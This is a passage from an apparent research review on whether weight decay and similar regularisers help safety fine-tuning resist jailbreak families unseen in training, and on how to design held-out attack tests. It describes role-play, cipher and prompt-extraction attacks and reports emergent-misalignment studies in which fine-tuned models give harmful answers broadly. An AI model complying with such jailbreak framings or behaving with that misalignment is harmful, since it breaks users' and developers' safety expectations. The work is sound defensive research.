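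The size of that gain depends on the training schedule. With 200 passes over CIFAR-10, adaptive decay beat the best fixed penalty by 4.3 points in a separate comparison, but with 50 passes it won by only 1.5. The fixed-penalty baseline may also have been weak. Pang and colleagues had reached 52.19% with an ordinary fixed penalty, using a slightly deeper network and a learning rate that dropped in sudden steps. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly, and Rice and colleagues had found that this gives worse results even at the best checkpoint. On full ImageNet, where the network underfits, the best adaptive and fixed settings performed essentially the same, at 26.84% and 26.71%.

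All three studies tested new images under the same L∞ limit as in training. AutoAttack searches the perturbations within that limit more thoroughly than PGD does, but it doesn't test any beyond it. In the terms used for jailbreaks, the experiments show that weight decay can reduce the request gap, but they provide no evidence about the transfer gap.

### Perturbations absent from training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for the transfer gap. The researchers trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They tested the classifiers trained under L∞ or L2 limits on the other six attacks, which were unseen in training: L1-limited changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, each optimised to fool the classifier.

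Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are not comparable across attacks. Kang and colleagues therefore summed a classifier's accuracy over six strengths of each attack, then divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on that attack could achieve at those strengths. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as if it had trained on the attack. The same correction would also be useful for jailbreaks.

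| L∞ limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ attacks | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild adversarial training tripled the mean score against attacks the classifier had never seen. Raising the limit beyond about 4 to 8 kept improving the score on L∞ attacks for a while but lowered the score on the others. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen a limit of 16 and made the classifier worse against the other attacks.

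A general loss of accuracy could explain part of the decline, since clean accuracy fell too, but not all of it. Classifiers trained under an L2 limit lost about as much clean accuracy, falling to 76.8%, yet their score on unseen attacks rose to 50.7. The choice of training attack evidently matters. Adding L∞ attacks to the L2 training doubled the computation required and raised the best score only to 50.9.

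*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports similar results for 32 attacks of five types. Training against elastic warping transferred poorly and sometimes made classifiers more vulnerable to other perturbations. More recent tests often use attacks closer to the training attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a defence that cleans an image before classifying it. One version, tuned under an L∞ limit, had 65.11% accuracy under L1 attacks and 73.57% under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. These are good results, but L∞, L1 and L2 all limit the size of pixel changes, so this is a narrower test of transfer than fog or warping.

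None of this work varied weight decay. Kang and colleagues fixed it at 0.0001, the value that did worst in the comparison by Pang and colleagues, so more weight decay might have changed their results in either direction.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks, with and without an L2 penalty of 0.001. Against the kind of attack used in training, the penalty usually added 3 to 6 points of accuracy for perturbations below 16/255. They also tested both networks on images with randomly swapped pixels, a change not used in training. The network with the penalty was more accurate at every proportion of swapped pixels, though the paper shows the size of the difference only in a plot.

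This is the most direct evidence from images that weight decay can help on an unseen perturbation, but it is weak. Random swapping is closer to noise than to an attack, since the swaps aren't chosen to do the most damage. The paper's more striking comparison, 63.1% accuracy against 31.7% with about a quarter of pixels swapped, is between the small network and one roughly 250 times larger that other researchers had trained, so it cannot isolate the effect of weight decay.

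In the same paper, Galloway and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Adversarial training under an L∞ limit gave 71% accuracy against the training attack, but an attacker could reduce accuracy to chance by changing a small number of well-chosen pixels. Adding weight decay of 0.05 to adversarial training made no difference, because training converged on the same solution with or without it. Weight decay without adversarial training gave moderate resistance to both attacks. From results like these, they concluded that weight decay was the sounder method overall. Later researchers mostly kept adversarial training and treated weight decay as one of its settings.

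### From image training to safety fine-tuning

The main obstacle to applying these results to language models is that the image classifiers underwent much more decay. Pang and colleagues trained for 110 passes over the data, mostly at a learning rate of 0.1. With λ = 0.0005 and the usual momentum, which multiplies the effect of each update by about ten, decay alone would halve the weights every 1,400 steps, or three and a half passes. Even their weakest penalty would halve them about every 18 passes. At the settings considered earlier for full fine-tuning of a language model, halving would take about 690,000 steps, and a safety fine-tune may last a thousand. LoRA with λ above 1 comes much closer to the amount of decay in the image classifiers.

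Long training from scratch remains normal for robust classifiers. Three of the four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) had trained for 300 passes over the training data, all under an L∞ limit. A safety fine-tune of one to five passes has less time to overfit in this way. Rice and colleagues found that a faster form of adversarial training could avoid robust overfitting altogether if it ran for 50 passes with a learning rate that ended at zero, a schedule closer in shape to fine-tuning. But in their L2 experiment on house numbers, the robust error began rising after only nine passes, so short training doesn't guarantee protection. Neither does starting from a trained network, because their ImageNet runs continued from classifiers that were already robust and still deteriorated badly.

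Weight decay may also work differently in these networks. Most of them normalise the output of their layers, so shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor leaves its output unchanged. In such layers, decay has to work mainly through the effective learning rate, as D'Angelo and colleagues describe, rather than by weakening memorised answers. The seven-point gain that Pang and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence that small weights favour general rules.

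The finding by Kang and colleagues depends less on long training, because they kept the number of passes fixed and varied only the strength of the attack. It suggests that safety fine-tuning harder against one family of jailbreaks could keep lowering the ASR on that family after the ASR on other families has started to rise. It is uncertain whether this happens in language models, since jailbreaks vary in wording and meaning and have no single measure of strength like the L∞ limit.

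## Weight decay and other regularisers in language-model fine-tuning

No published study tests weight decay in safety fine-tuning against unseen attack families, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Some studies measure how weight decay affects loss and memorisation in ordinary fine-tuning. Others do not examine weight decay but are more relevant to the transfer gap, because they test whether a model trained on a narrow dataset learns a narrow rule or a broad one.

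### Loss on new data

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens (word fragments). Only 4 million of these came from the target domain, which was mathematics, code or instruction following. In the weight decay test, the models trained on the target tokens 32 times at the end of training. Changing the weight decay had only a small and noisy effect on the loss, even though a regulariser ought to help when so little data is repeated so often.

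Weight decay may have had too little time to act. Each training step covered about 4 million tokens, so 32 passes over the target data took only about 32 steps. Even at the peak learning rate of 0.003, a λ of 0.1 shrinks the weights by 1% in 32 steps.

The result was similar at a more realistic scale. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, on demonstrations of how to navigate websites. Tuning the weight decay improved accuracy by less than 2%. Replay, which mixes general instruction data into the fine-tuning set, improved it by up to 4.5%.

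Kotha and Liang had reason to expect more from weight decay. In a toy linear regression with 400 inputs, they first fitted a large general dataset and then fitted the remaining error on a small target dataset. When the target dataset had fewer than 400 examples, the second fit picked up noise. A well-chosen L2 penalty fixed this better than the best amount of replay. They treat weight decay as the natural equivalent of this penalty in language models, and conclude from its poor results there that researchers need to rethink how they regularise fine-tuning.

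The penalty in the toy model applies to the second fit, which is the change from the pretrained solution. Its closest equivalent in a language model is therefore a penalty on distance from the original weights, or weight decay on a LoRA fine-tune, rather than ordinary weight decay in full fine-tuning.

To limit over-refusal, most safety fine-tuning recipes already include ordinary requests, which resemble replay data. The replay results suggest that these requests could also help the model refuse new harmful requests. Kotha and Liang measured loss on data of the same kind as the target data, though, so this would affect the request gap, not the transfer gap.

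### Memorisation of training examples

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation more directly, using membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training set. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random one from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

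The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on news classification, general conversations and medical exam questions, making three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 examples. They then repeated the training with AdamW at four values of the weight decay coefficient λ and recorded the strongest of their attacks each time.

| Weight decay λ | News: AUC | Conversations: AUC | Medical: AUC | News: validation loss minus training loss |
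|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | 0.059 |
| 0.0001 | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.721 | 0.776 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.763 | 0.723 | 0.775 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.059 |

Ran and colleagues found that increasing weight decay a thousandfold changed the AUC by at most 0.003, and concluded that weight decay doesn't work against membership inference in LoRA fine-tuning. This is right for the values they tried, but those values are all weak. At the LoRA settings worked through earlier, a λ of 0.1 removes about 4% of what LoRA has added after 1,000 steps. The experiment doesn't show what a λ of 2 or 5 would do.

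Other regularisers did work at settings developers could plausibly use. Dropout randomly switches off a share of the trained units at each step. At 95%, it lowered the best AUC by as much as 0.154 and left performance roughly stable. Leaving two kinds of layer out of the fine-tune lowered the AUC by 0.121 to 0.145 but somewhat reduced performance on the medical questions. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model, brought the AUC close to 0.5, but training took 7 to 31 times as long and validation loss rose noticeably.

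The number of passes also had a large effect. The best AUC approached 1 after ten passes, and validation loss had begun to rise before then. Early stopping therefore limits this kind of memorisation too.

Dropout looks like a better first choice than ordinary weight decay for a developer who wants to try one regulariser on held-out attacks. But less memorisation of individual prompts may not mean better transfer, since a model that relies on templates could have a low AUC and still fail against every new attack family.

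### Stronger effects in pretraining

Weight decay matters in pretraining. Han and colleagues found that, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the λ with the lowest validation loss after pretraining was between 0.5 and 1.0. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual 0.1 was best.

The weight decay (λ) that worked best for later fine-tuning was often higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Models trained on 140 tokens per parameter had validation losses of 2.609 with λ = 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. But after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the models with 0.3 and 1.0 did better than the one with 0.1, and 0.3 was the best of the values tested.

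Han and colleagues offer some possible explanations, which they describe as correlational. A λ of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which words attend to which. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, were also generally more accurate at detecting a text's sentiment or topic in models pretrained with more decay. If the same were true of harm, it might be an easier cue to use in fine-tuning and so compete better with templates, but nobody probed for harm in these models.

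Han and colleagues tested the safety task without jailbreaks, so the improvement on it could just reflect faster learning of plain refusals. Most developers who do safety fine-tuning start from a finished model, so they can't change the weight decay used in pretraining.

### How much decay the training settings apply

We can compare these experiments by ηλT, the product of the learning rate η, the decay coefficient λ and the number of steps T, because decay alone shrinks each weight to about e^(−ηλT) of its initial value.

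Han and colleagues give enough detail to calculate it for several kinds of training on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. The step counts below follow from their dataset and batch sizes, assuming the mathematics runs made three passes over the data, as their other fine-tunes did.

| Training run | Peak η | λ | Steps T | ηλT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 30 billion tokens, usual decay | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 14,300 | 0.57 |
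| Pretraining on 30 billion tokens, strongest decay | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 14,300 | 5.7 |
| Mathematics fine-tuning, weakest non-zero decay | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,280 | 0.0013 |
| Mathematics fine-tuning, strongest decay | 0.00006 | 1.0 | 37,000 | 2.2 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0.00001 | not reported | 950–1,030 | 0.001 if λ = 0.1 |

The learning rate falls during all of these runs, so the true products are roughly half as large. The comparison between rows hardly changes.

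Han and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size, schedule and number of passes for the safety fine-tune, but no weight decay. The omission makes little practical difference, because the total decay would be tiny at any of the usual values of the weight-decay coefficient λ. Pretraining at the usual λ applies several hundred times as much decay, which may be enough to explain why decay has clear effects in pretraining and almost none in fine-tuning.

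The mathematics runs are more interesting because their strongest settings would shrink the weights substantially. Han and colleagues used these runs to check whether more weight decay in pretraining helped regardless of the fine-tuning settings, and it did. They draw no separate conclusion about decay during fine-tuning. Repeating the same grid on safety data, with some attack families held out, would test fairly directly whether decay during fine-tuning reduces overfitting to the training attacks. A LoRA version would be easier to interpret because it would leave the pretrained weights intact.

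### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Emergent misalignment is some evidence that fine-tuning tends to produce general solutions even without special regularisation. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area starts giving harmful answers in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines why this happens.

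A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice was a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice enough to remove the broad misalignment left the model giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

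To get a narrow solution, they had to add a penalty to the training loss:

L = L(bad medical advice) + β · KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

The KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. The researchers calculated it on advice about other subjects, so the penalty discouraged any change in behaviour outside medicine. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

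They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways, using rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA adapters and a single vector added to the model's activations.

For efficiency, they scaled each trained solution up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution usually reached its best loss at a smaller norm, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution could reach at any size. For stability, they mixed random noise into the trained weights x:

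x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of it to add. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased. Finally, they removed the KL penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training, and the model went back to the general solution.

Efficiency here means much the same as in the circuit theory of Varma and colleagues, namely low loss for little weight. Weight decay should therefore favour the general solution, although nobody varied it in these experiments. Training repeatedly on very few examples could produce a narrow solution, with about 4 examples for rank 1 and between 15 and 25 for rank 32. This also fits the theory that memorising is more efficient only when the dataset is small, though these models also gave bad medical advice much less often.

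A general rule for refusal might also need only small weights. A chat model already refuses most plain harmful requests, so it must have some internal basis for recognising harm. Strengthening that basis could need smaller weights than building detectors for dozens of attack templates. If so, ordinary training would tend to produce refusals that transfer to new attacks, and weight decay might help a little.

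However, the analogy has a serious weakness. The general solution in these experiments may be easier to learn because it leaves out a condition. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to judge whether each question is medical, and any uncertainty raises its loss, whereas a model that gives bad advice on everything doesn't have to make that judgement. The equivalent for refusal is to refuse everything. Once harmless examples rule that out, the model needs some condition for refusing. That condition could be the harm in the request or the presence of a template, and the experiments on medical advice don't show which is easier to learn.

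With a smaller β, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but the misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. The penalty had suppressed the general solution without replacing it. A penalty in safety fine-tuning could similarly keep a template shortcut just below the level at which tests detect it.

### Doubts about the preference for general solutions

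Later work in 2026 disagrees on how general these solutions are. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, support the original result. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for a run that fitted the financial data at least as well as another but showed less broad misalignment. The differences were small and shrank as they added test questions.

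In most cases, a lower training loss went with more broad misalignment, whatever the learning-rate schedule. This is mild evidence that changing optimiser settings won't help much. D'Angelo and colleagues' account implies that changing the learning rate could imitate the benefits of weight decay, but here changing the schedule had little effect on generalisation beyond its effect on the training loss. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and it did not vary weight decay.

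In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is much more local than the word "general" suggests. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers for evil content. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts nearer the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07).

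The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

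This is discouraging for jailbreak defence, because a jailbreak often changes the format of a request while keeping its content. If refusal training generalises in the same way, fine-tuning on role-play attacks should transfer fairly well to other role-play attacks and poorly to requests in code or a cipher. It also suggests measuring, before training, how far each held-out attack family is from the training prompts, which takes little compute. The correlation is somewhat noisy, because the scoring model's ratings of the answers correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.6).

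Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a problem that applies directly to safety data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The good advice seemed very effective, because forty examples were enough to restore normal behaviour and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice.

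But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again in the last round, so its apparent robustness had depended largely on the difference in length. Refusals in safety datasets tend to be short and alike, so a similar artefact could make a safety fine-tune look more robust than it is. A comparison of regularisers should at least hold answer length constant.

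Rao and colleagues also found no strong sign of misalignment on a standard jailbreak benchmark. Emergent misalignment mostly changes how models answer harmless questions and has little effect on how they handle harmful ones, so findings about it may be only weak evidence about refusal.

### Penalties that hold behaviour in place

A small experiment from 2026 comes nearer to the question, because it varied a regulariser and tested a template that was absent from training. The model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which refused only about 20% of harmful requests when a template presented them as research for a novel. The researcher trained a LoRA addition with this loss:

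L = ‖a(wrapped request) − a(plain request)‖² + β · KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

Here a is the model's activation at layer 18 of 28. The first term trains the model to process a request inside the template the same way it processes the plain request, which it mostly refuses. The KL term penalises changes in the response to the plain request. This method, called conceptual fusion, resembles a method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

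Without a penalty, the model stopped refusing and treated every request as the same simple programming exercise. But a strong penalty prevented most of the improvement. As the penalty weight β fell from 8 to 1/64, the model refused more requests in the training template and in a second template, about a screenwriter, that it had never seen in training. At β = 1/8, it refused slightly under 90% of requests in the training template. At β = 1/64, it did best on the second template but began to refuse fewer plain harmful requests.

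Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own refusals did worse than conceptual fusion against both templates. It also made the model refuse at least 72% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 58%, whereas conceptual fusion did not appear to increase over-refusal. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ordinary fine-tuning had no harmless examples to learn from.

These results rest on 50 held-out requests and one new template. With 50 requests, a measured refusal rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 79% to 96%. The screenwriter template closely resembles the novelist one, so both would belong to the same attack family under most definitions. The researcher also used the same 50 requests to compare settings and to report results, so they were not fully held out.

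The penalty is also quite different from weight decay. It limits changes in the model's responses to certain prompts, but does not penalise large weight changes that leave those responses the same. Weakening it improved refusal on both templates, so it seems to have made the fix less effective overall, rather than causing the model to overfit to one template. The experiment does not support the idea that less regularisation improves transfer in general.

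Researchers also use related penalties to keep a safe model safe while someone fine-tunes it on other data. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes adaptive regularisation for this, and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) changes how fine-tuning represents the weights. Staying close to the starting model helps in that setting because the model already behaves as the developer wants. In safety fine-tuning against new jailbreaks, however, the starting model is vulnerable to those jailbreaks, and a penalty that keeps the model close to it can preserve that vulnerability along with its useful abilities and existing refusals. A regulariser's success at preventing safety loss is therefore weak evidence that it will help a model refuse attacks it has never seen.

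## How a held-out attack test is built

To test a regulariser on unseen attacks, researchers must decide what counts as unseen. A test prompt can contain a new request, a new template or a new kind of attack, and a good result supports a different claim in each case.

### Levels of holding out

The table runs roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What is new in the test | Example | Claim that a low ASR supports |
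|---|---|---|
| The request | A new harmful request in a role-play template from training | The model has not just memorised its training prompts |
| The template | A role-play template written for the test | Refusal does not depend on the exact wording of the training templates |
| The attack family | Translation, after training on role-play only | Refusal carries over to at least one other kind of attack |
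| The data source | Attacks that other people collected and formatted | Refusal does not depend on the habits of one group of prompt writers |
| The attacker's strategy | Attacks designed against the finished model | The model resists attackers who know the defence, up to the effort they spent |

Testing on a new data source is stricter than testing on a new attack family only if the source contains new families, because two collections of role-play jailbreaks may differ in little but formatting. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests filters on new sources by leaving out one dataset at a time.

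Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for several of these levels. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses it for new variants of attacks that a defence has already been given examples of. In one case, the defence was given requests in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes and was tested on requests in Morse code. Success on this test supports a claim about ciphers, but not about role-play.

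*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares a claim with clear limits to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a jailbreak defence can be just as specific if it lists the attack families used in training, those used in the test and the number of tries per request.

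### Leaving one family out

With only one held-out family, the result may depend on which family the researcher happened to choose. The leave-one-family-out procedure gives every family a turn:

1. Sort the attacks into families by how they work, before looking at any results.
2. Divide the harmful requests into training, validation and test requests, with no request in more than one set. Do the same with the harmless requests.
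3. Run every family against the undefended model, meaning the model before safety fine-tuning, using the test requests.
4. Set aside one family for the final test and another for validation, and train on the rest.
5. Choose the weight decay and any other settings by their results on the validation family.
6. Run the chosen model on the test family and the training families, using the test requests for both.
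7. Repeat from step 4 until every family has been the test family once. Report the result for each family as well as the average.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a detector of prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. The test held out each of four attack families in turn from both training and validation. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the held-out families and flagged no harmless prompts. However, all four families had the same goal, so they may have been more alike than role-play and translation attacks are.

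The number of tries per request has to stay the same throughout. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives each attack the same number of queries with a defence as without it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison that scored one attack on the best of 392 answers and another on a single answer. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Even harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded against Llama 2 7B 83% of the time when Chouldechova and colleagues counted the best of 50 highly randomised answers.

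### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the reduction in ASR on unseen families divided by the reduction on seen ones:

R = (U₀ − U₁) / (S₀ − S₁)

The transfer ratio is (U₀ − U₁)/(S₀ − S₁), where U is the attack success rate (ASR) on unseen attack families and S is the ASR on seen ones. The subscript 0 marks the undefended model, and 1 marks the model after safety fine-tuning. If training lowers the ASR from 80% to 5% on seen families and from 70% to 40% on unseen ones, the ratio is 30/75 = 0.4, meaning the drop on unseen families is 40% as large as the drop on seen ones.

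Unlike the transfer gap, which is 35 points here, the ratio depends on the undefended model's ASR. If that model's ASR on the unseen families had been 40% instead of 70%, the ratio would be 0. At 30%, the ratio would be negative (−0.13) because training would have made those attacks more effective.

The ratio can't exceed U₀/(S₀ − S₁), which is 0.93 here, so it will be low for a family that rarely worked before training. It also becomes unstable when training barely changes the ASR on seen families, because the denominator is then close to zero. Readers therefore need all four ASRs to interpret it.

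### Prompts and families that are too alike

Near-duplicate prompts can make a test easier than it looks. For *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 16 models to the same questions to train classifiers of harmful answers. A random split would have put one model's answer to a question in the training data and another's in the test, so they kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split.

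Comparing embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) can find paraphrases that exact text matching misses. Fomin compared 18 datasets this way and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless prompts, but even these can make over-refusal look rarer than it is.

A large test set may also contain very few distinct requests. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that the 500 published prompts for one attack family all shared one harmful request and differed mainly in their suffixes. They built a new set with 850 different requests. One detector for Llama 3 caught 0.2% of the original prompts and 0.7% of the new ones, so its failure was not specific to that one request, which testing on the original prompts alone couldn't have established.

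Held-out attacks can also come from the same family as a training attack. The main tests in *AttentionSwitch* used three kinds of harmful prompt in training and six held-out attacks. Five of the six search automatically for strings of tokens that jailbreak the model, as does one of the training attacks. Only the sixth, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, works in a clearly different way. An average over the six therefore mostly measures performance against attacks similar to one used in training.

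Fomin's results suggest how much overlap between training and test families can matter. AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, lie close together in the activations of Llama 3.1. A classifier got 71.1% of their prompts right when only the collection under test was left out of training, but 44.6% when both were left out. Researchers can look for such overlap before training by searching for phrases that templates share and by measuring distances between families in the model's activations. Families that overlap heavily should all go in training or all go in the test.

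### Attacks that never worked

Undefended Llama 3.1 already rejected 87.47% of the attacks in the AttentionSwitch tests, and 97.45% of those in one of the unseen families. A defence could lower the attack success rate on that family by at most 2.55 points, so a final rate near zero there is almost no evidence of transfer.

Peng and colleagues leave out attack strategies that never work on the undefended model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applies a stricter filter to training data, keeping only examples where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak.

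Filtering test prompts like this can create a false improvement, because models' answers vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, those scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Suppose a jailbreak works on 30% of tries, and a researcher keeps it because it worked on the first. It will fail on the next try 70% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. The baseline ASR therefore has to come from new answers generated after the filtering.

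### Unreliable judges

Most studies use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common judging methods and notes that they define success differently, so they can disagree about the same answer. Jeon and colleagues measured agreement among seven judges with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.23 overall and 0.095 for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

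Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judging errors when each request gets one try:

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successes on the first and counts more failures as successes on the second. The same difference in error rates between seen and unseen families would produce a 14-point transfer gap even if the true success rates were equal.

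Estimates of judges' accuracy depend heavily on which answers people check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracy close to chance. On plain harmful requests, one common judge classified as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correctly. But people labeled only answers that a different judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The AttentionSwitch researchers sampled answers at random, and their judge agreed with a human on 97.22% of 540 answers. Only 180 of these responded to harmful prompts, spread over nine attack types, so the check could easily have missed a weakness on one type.

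In a better check, people would label answers from every family, including some that the judge marked as safe, without knowing which model wrote them. Some of the requests may need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test, and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of them.

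### Models that refuse everything

A model that refuses every prompt has an ASR of zero on every family. The AttentionSwitch paper reports a similar case. After full fine-tuning on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 rejected 98.68% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 4.4% of ordinary prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 53% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The ASR fell by 11.2 points on both the seen and the unseen attacks, so the transfer ratio is 1.0 even though the model is nearly useless.

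Ordinary harmless prompts are enough to expose that model. They would not expose one that refuses anything inside a familiar attack template, because ordinary prompts don't contain such templates. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary chatbot conversations, which leaves this problem open. Tests such as XSTest use harmless questions with alarming words, like how to "shoot" a goal in football, and can reveal a model that reacts to single words. To find out whether a model reacts to templates, researchers have to put harmless requests inside the templates themselves:

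| What the model has learned to recognise | Harmful, familiar template | Harmful, new template | Harmless, familiar template | Harmless, new template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| The training templates | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Anything that looks like a jailbreak | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish the first row from the last. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* includes harmless prompts written to look like attacks, which help separate the two rows.

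Real models will fall somewhere between these rows, so the useful figure is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests in a new template and 55% of harmless ones barely distinguishes the two in that template. The undefended model needs the same test, because it may already refuse some harmless requests in these templates.

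### Counting attempts and counting families

Suppose a model resists all 100 attempts from one attack family. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and 100 prompts made by combining ten requests with ten templates provide less information than 100 independent attempts.

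More attempts give a more precise estimate for the families in the test, but little information about other families. Suppose five held-out families have transfer gaps of 5, 10, 40, 15 and 30 points. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is 14.6, so the standard error is 14.6/√5 = 6.5. With only five values, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side (from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom), or from about 2 to 38 points.

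Comparing 1,000 pooled attempts on these families, with an ASR of 25%, to 1,000 attempts on seen families, with an ASR of 5%, would give an interval of about 17 to 23 percentage points for the difference. That narrow interval describes only these five families. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise note that their own intervals, obtained by resampling prompts, do not cover unseen jailbreak strategies. If the spread between families stayed the same, narrowing the wider interval to 10 points on each side would require eleven families.

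Even the wider interval somewhat understates the uncertainty. Its calculation assumes that the families are a random sample of all attack families, but researchers usually test the ones with published code. The results also aren't fully independent, because the runs share many of their training attacks.

Comparing two training methods is easier, because each family can serve as its own control. Suppose the ASR on seen families was 5% throughout, so the ASRs on the five held-out families were 10%, 15%, 45%, 20% and 35%. Suppose also that weight decay lowers them to 7%, 11%, 38%, 17% and 27%. The drops average only 5 points, but they are similar across families, and the 95% interval for the average runs from about 2 to 8 points. Five families can therefore be enough to detect a small, consistent effect of weight decay, although they give a poor estimate of the transfer gap.

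### Choosing the weight decay without using the test family

A researcher who tries several values of λ on the test family and reports the best result is using that family as a tuning set. Suppose four values all have a true ASR of 40%, and the researcher measures each on 200 attempts, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured ASR will be about 3.6 points below 40% on average, and this will look like a benefit of the chosen λ.

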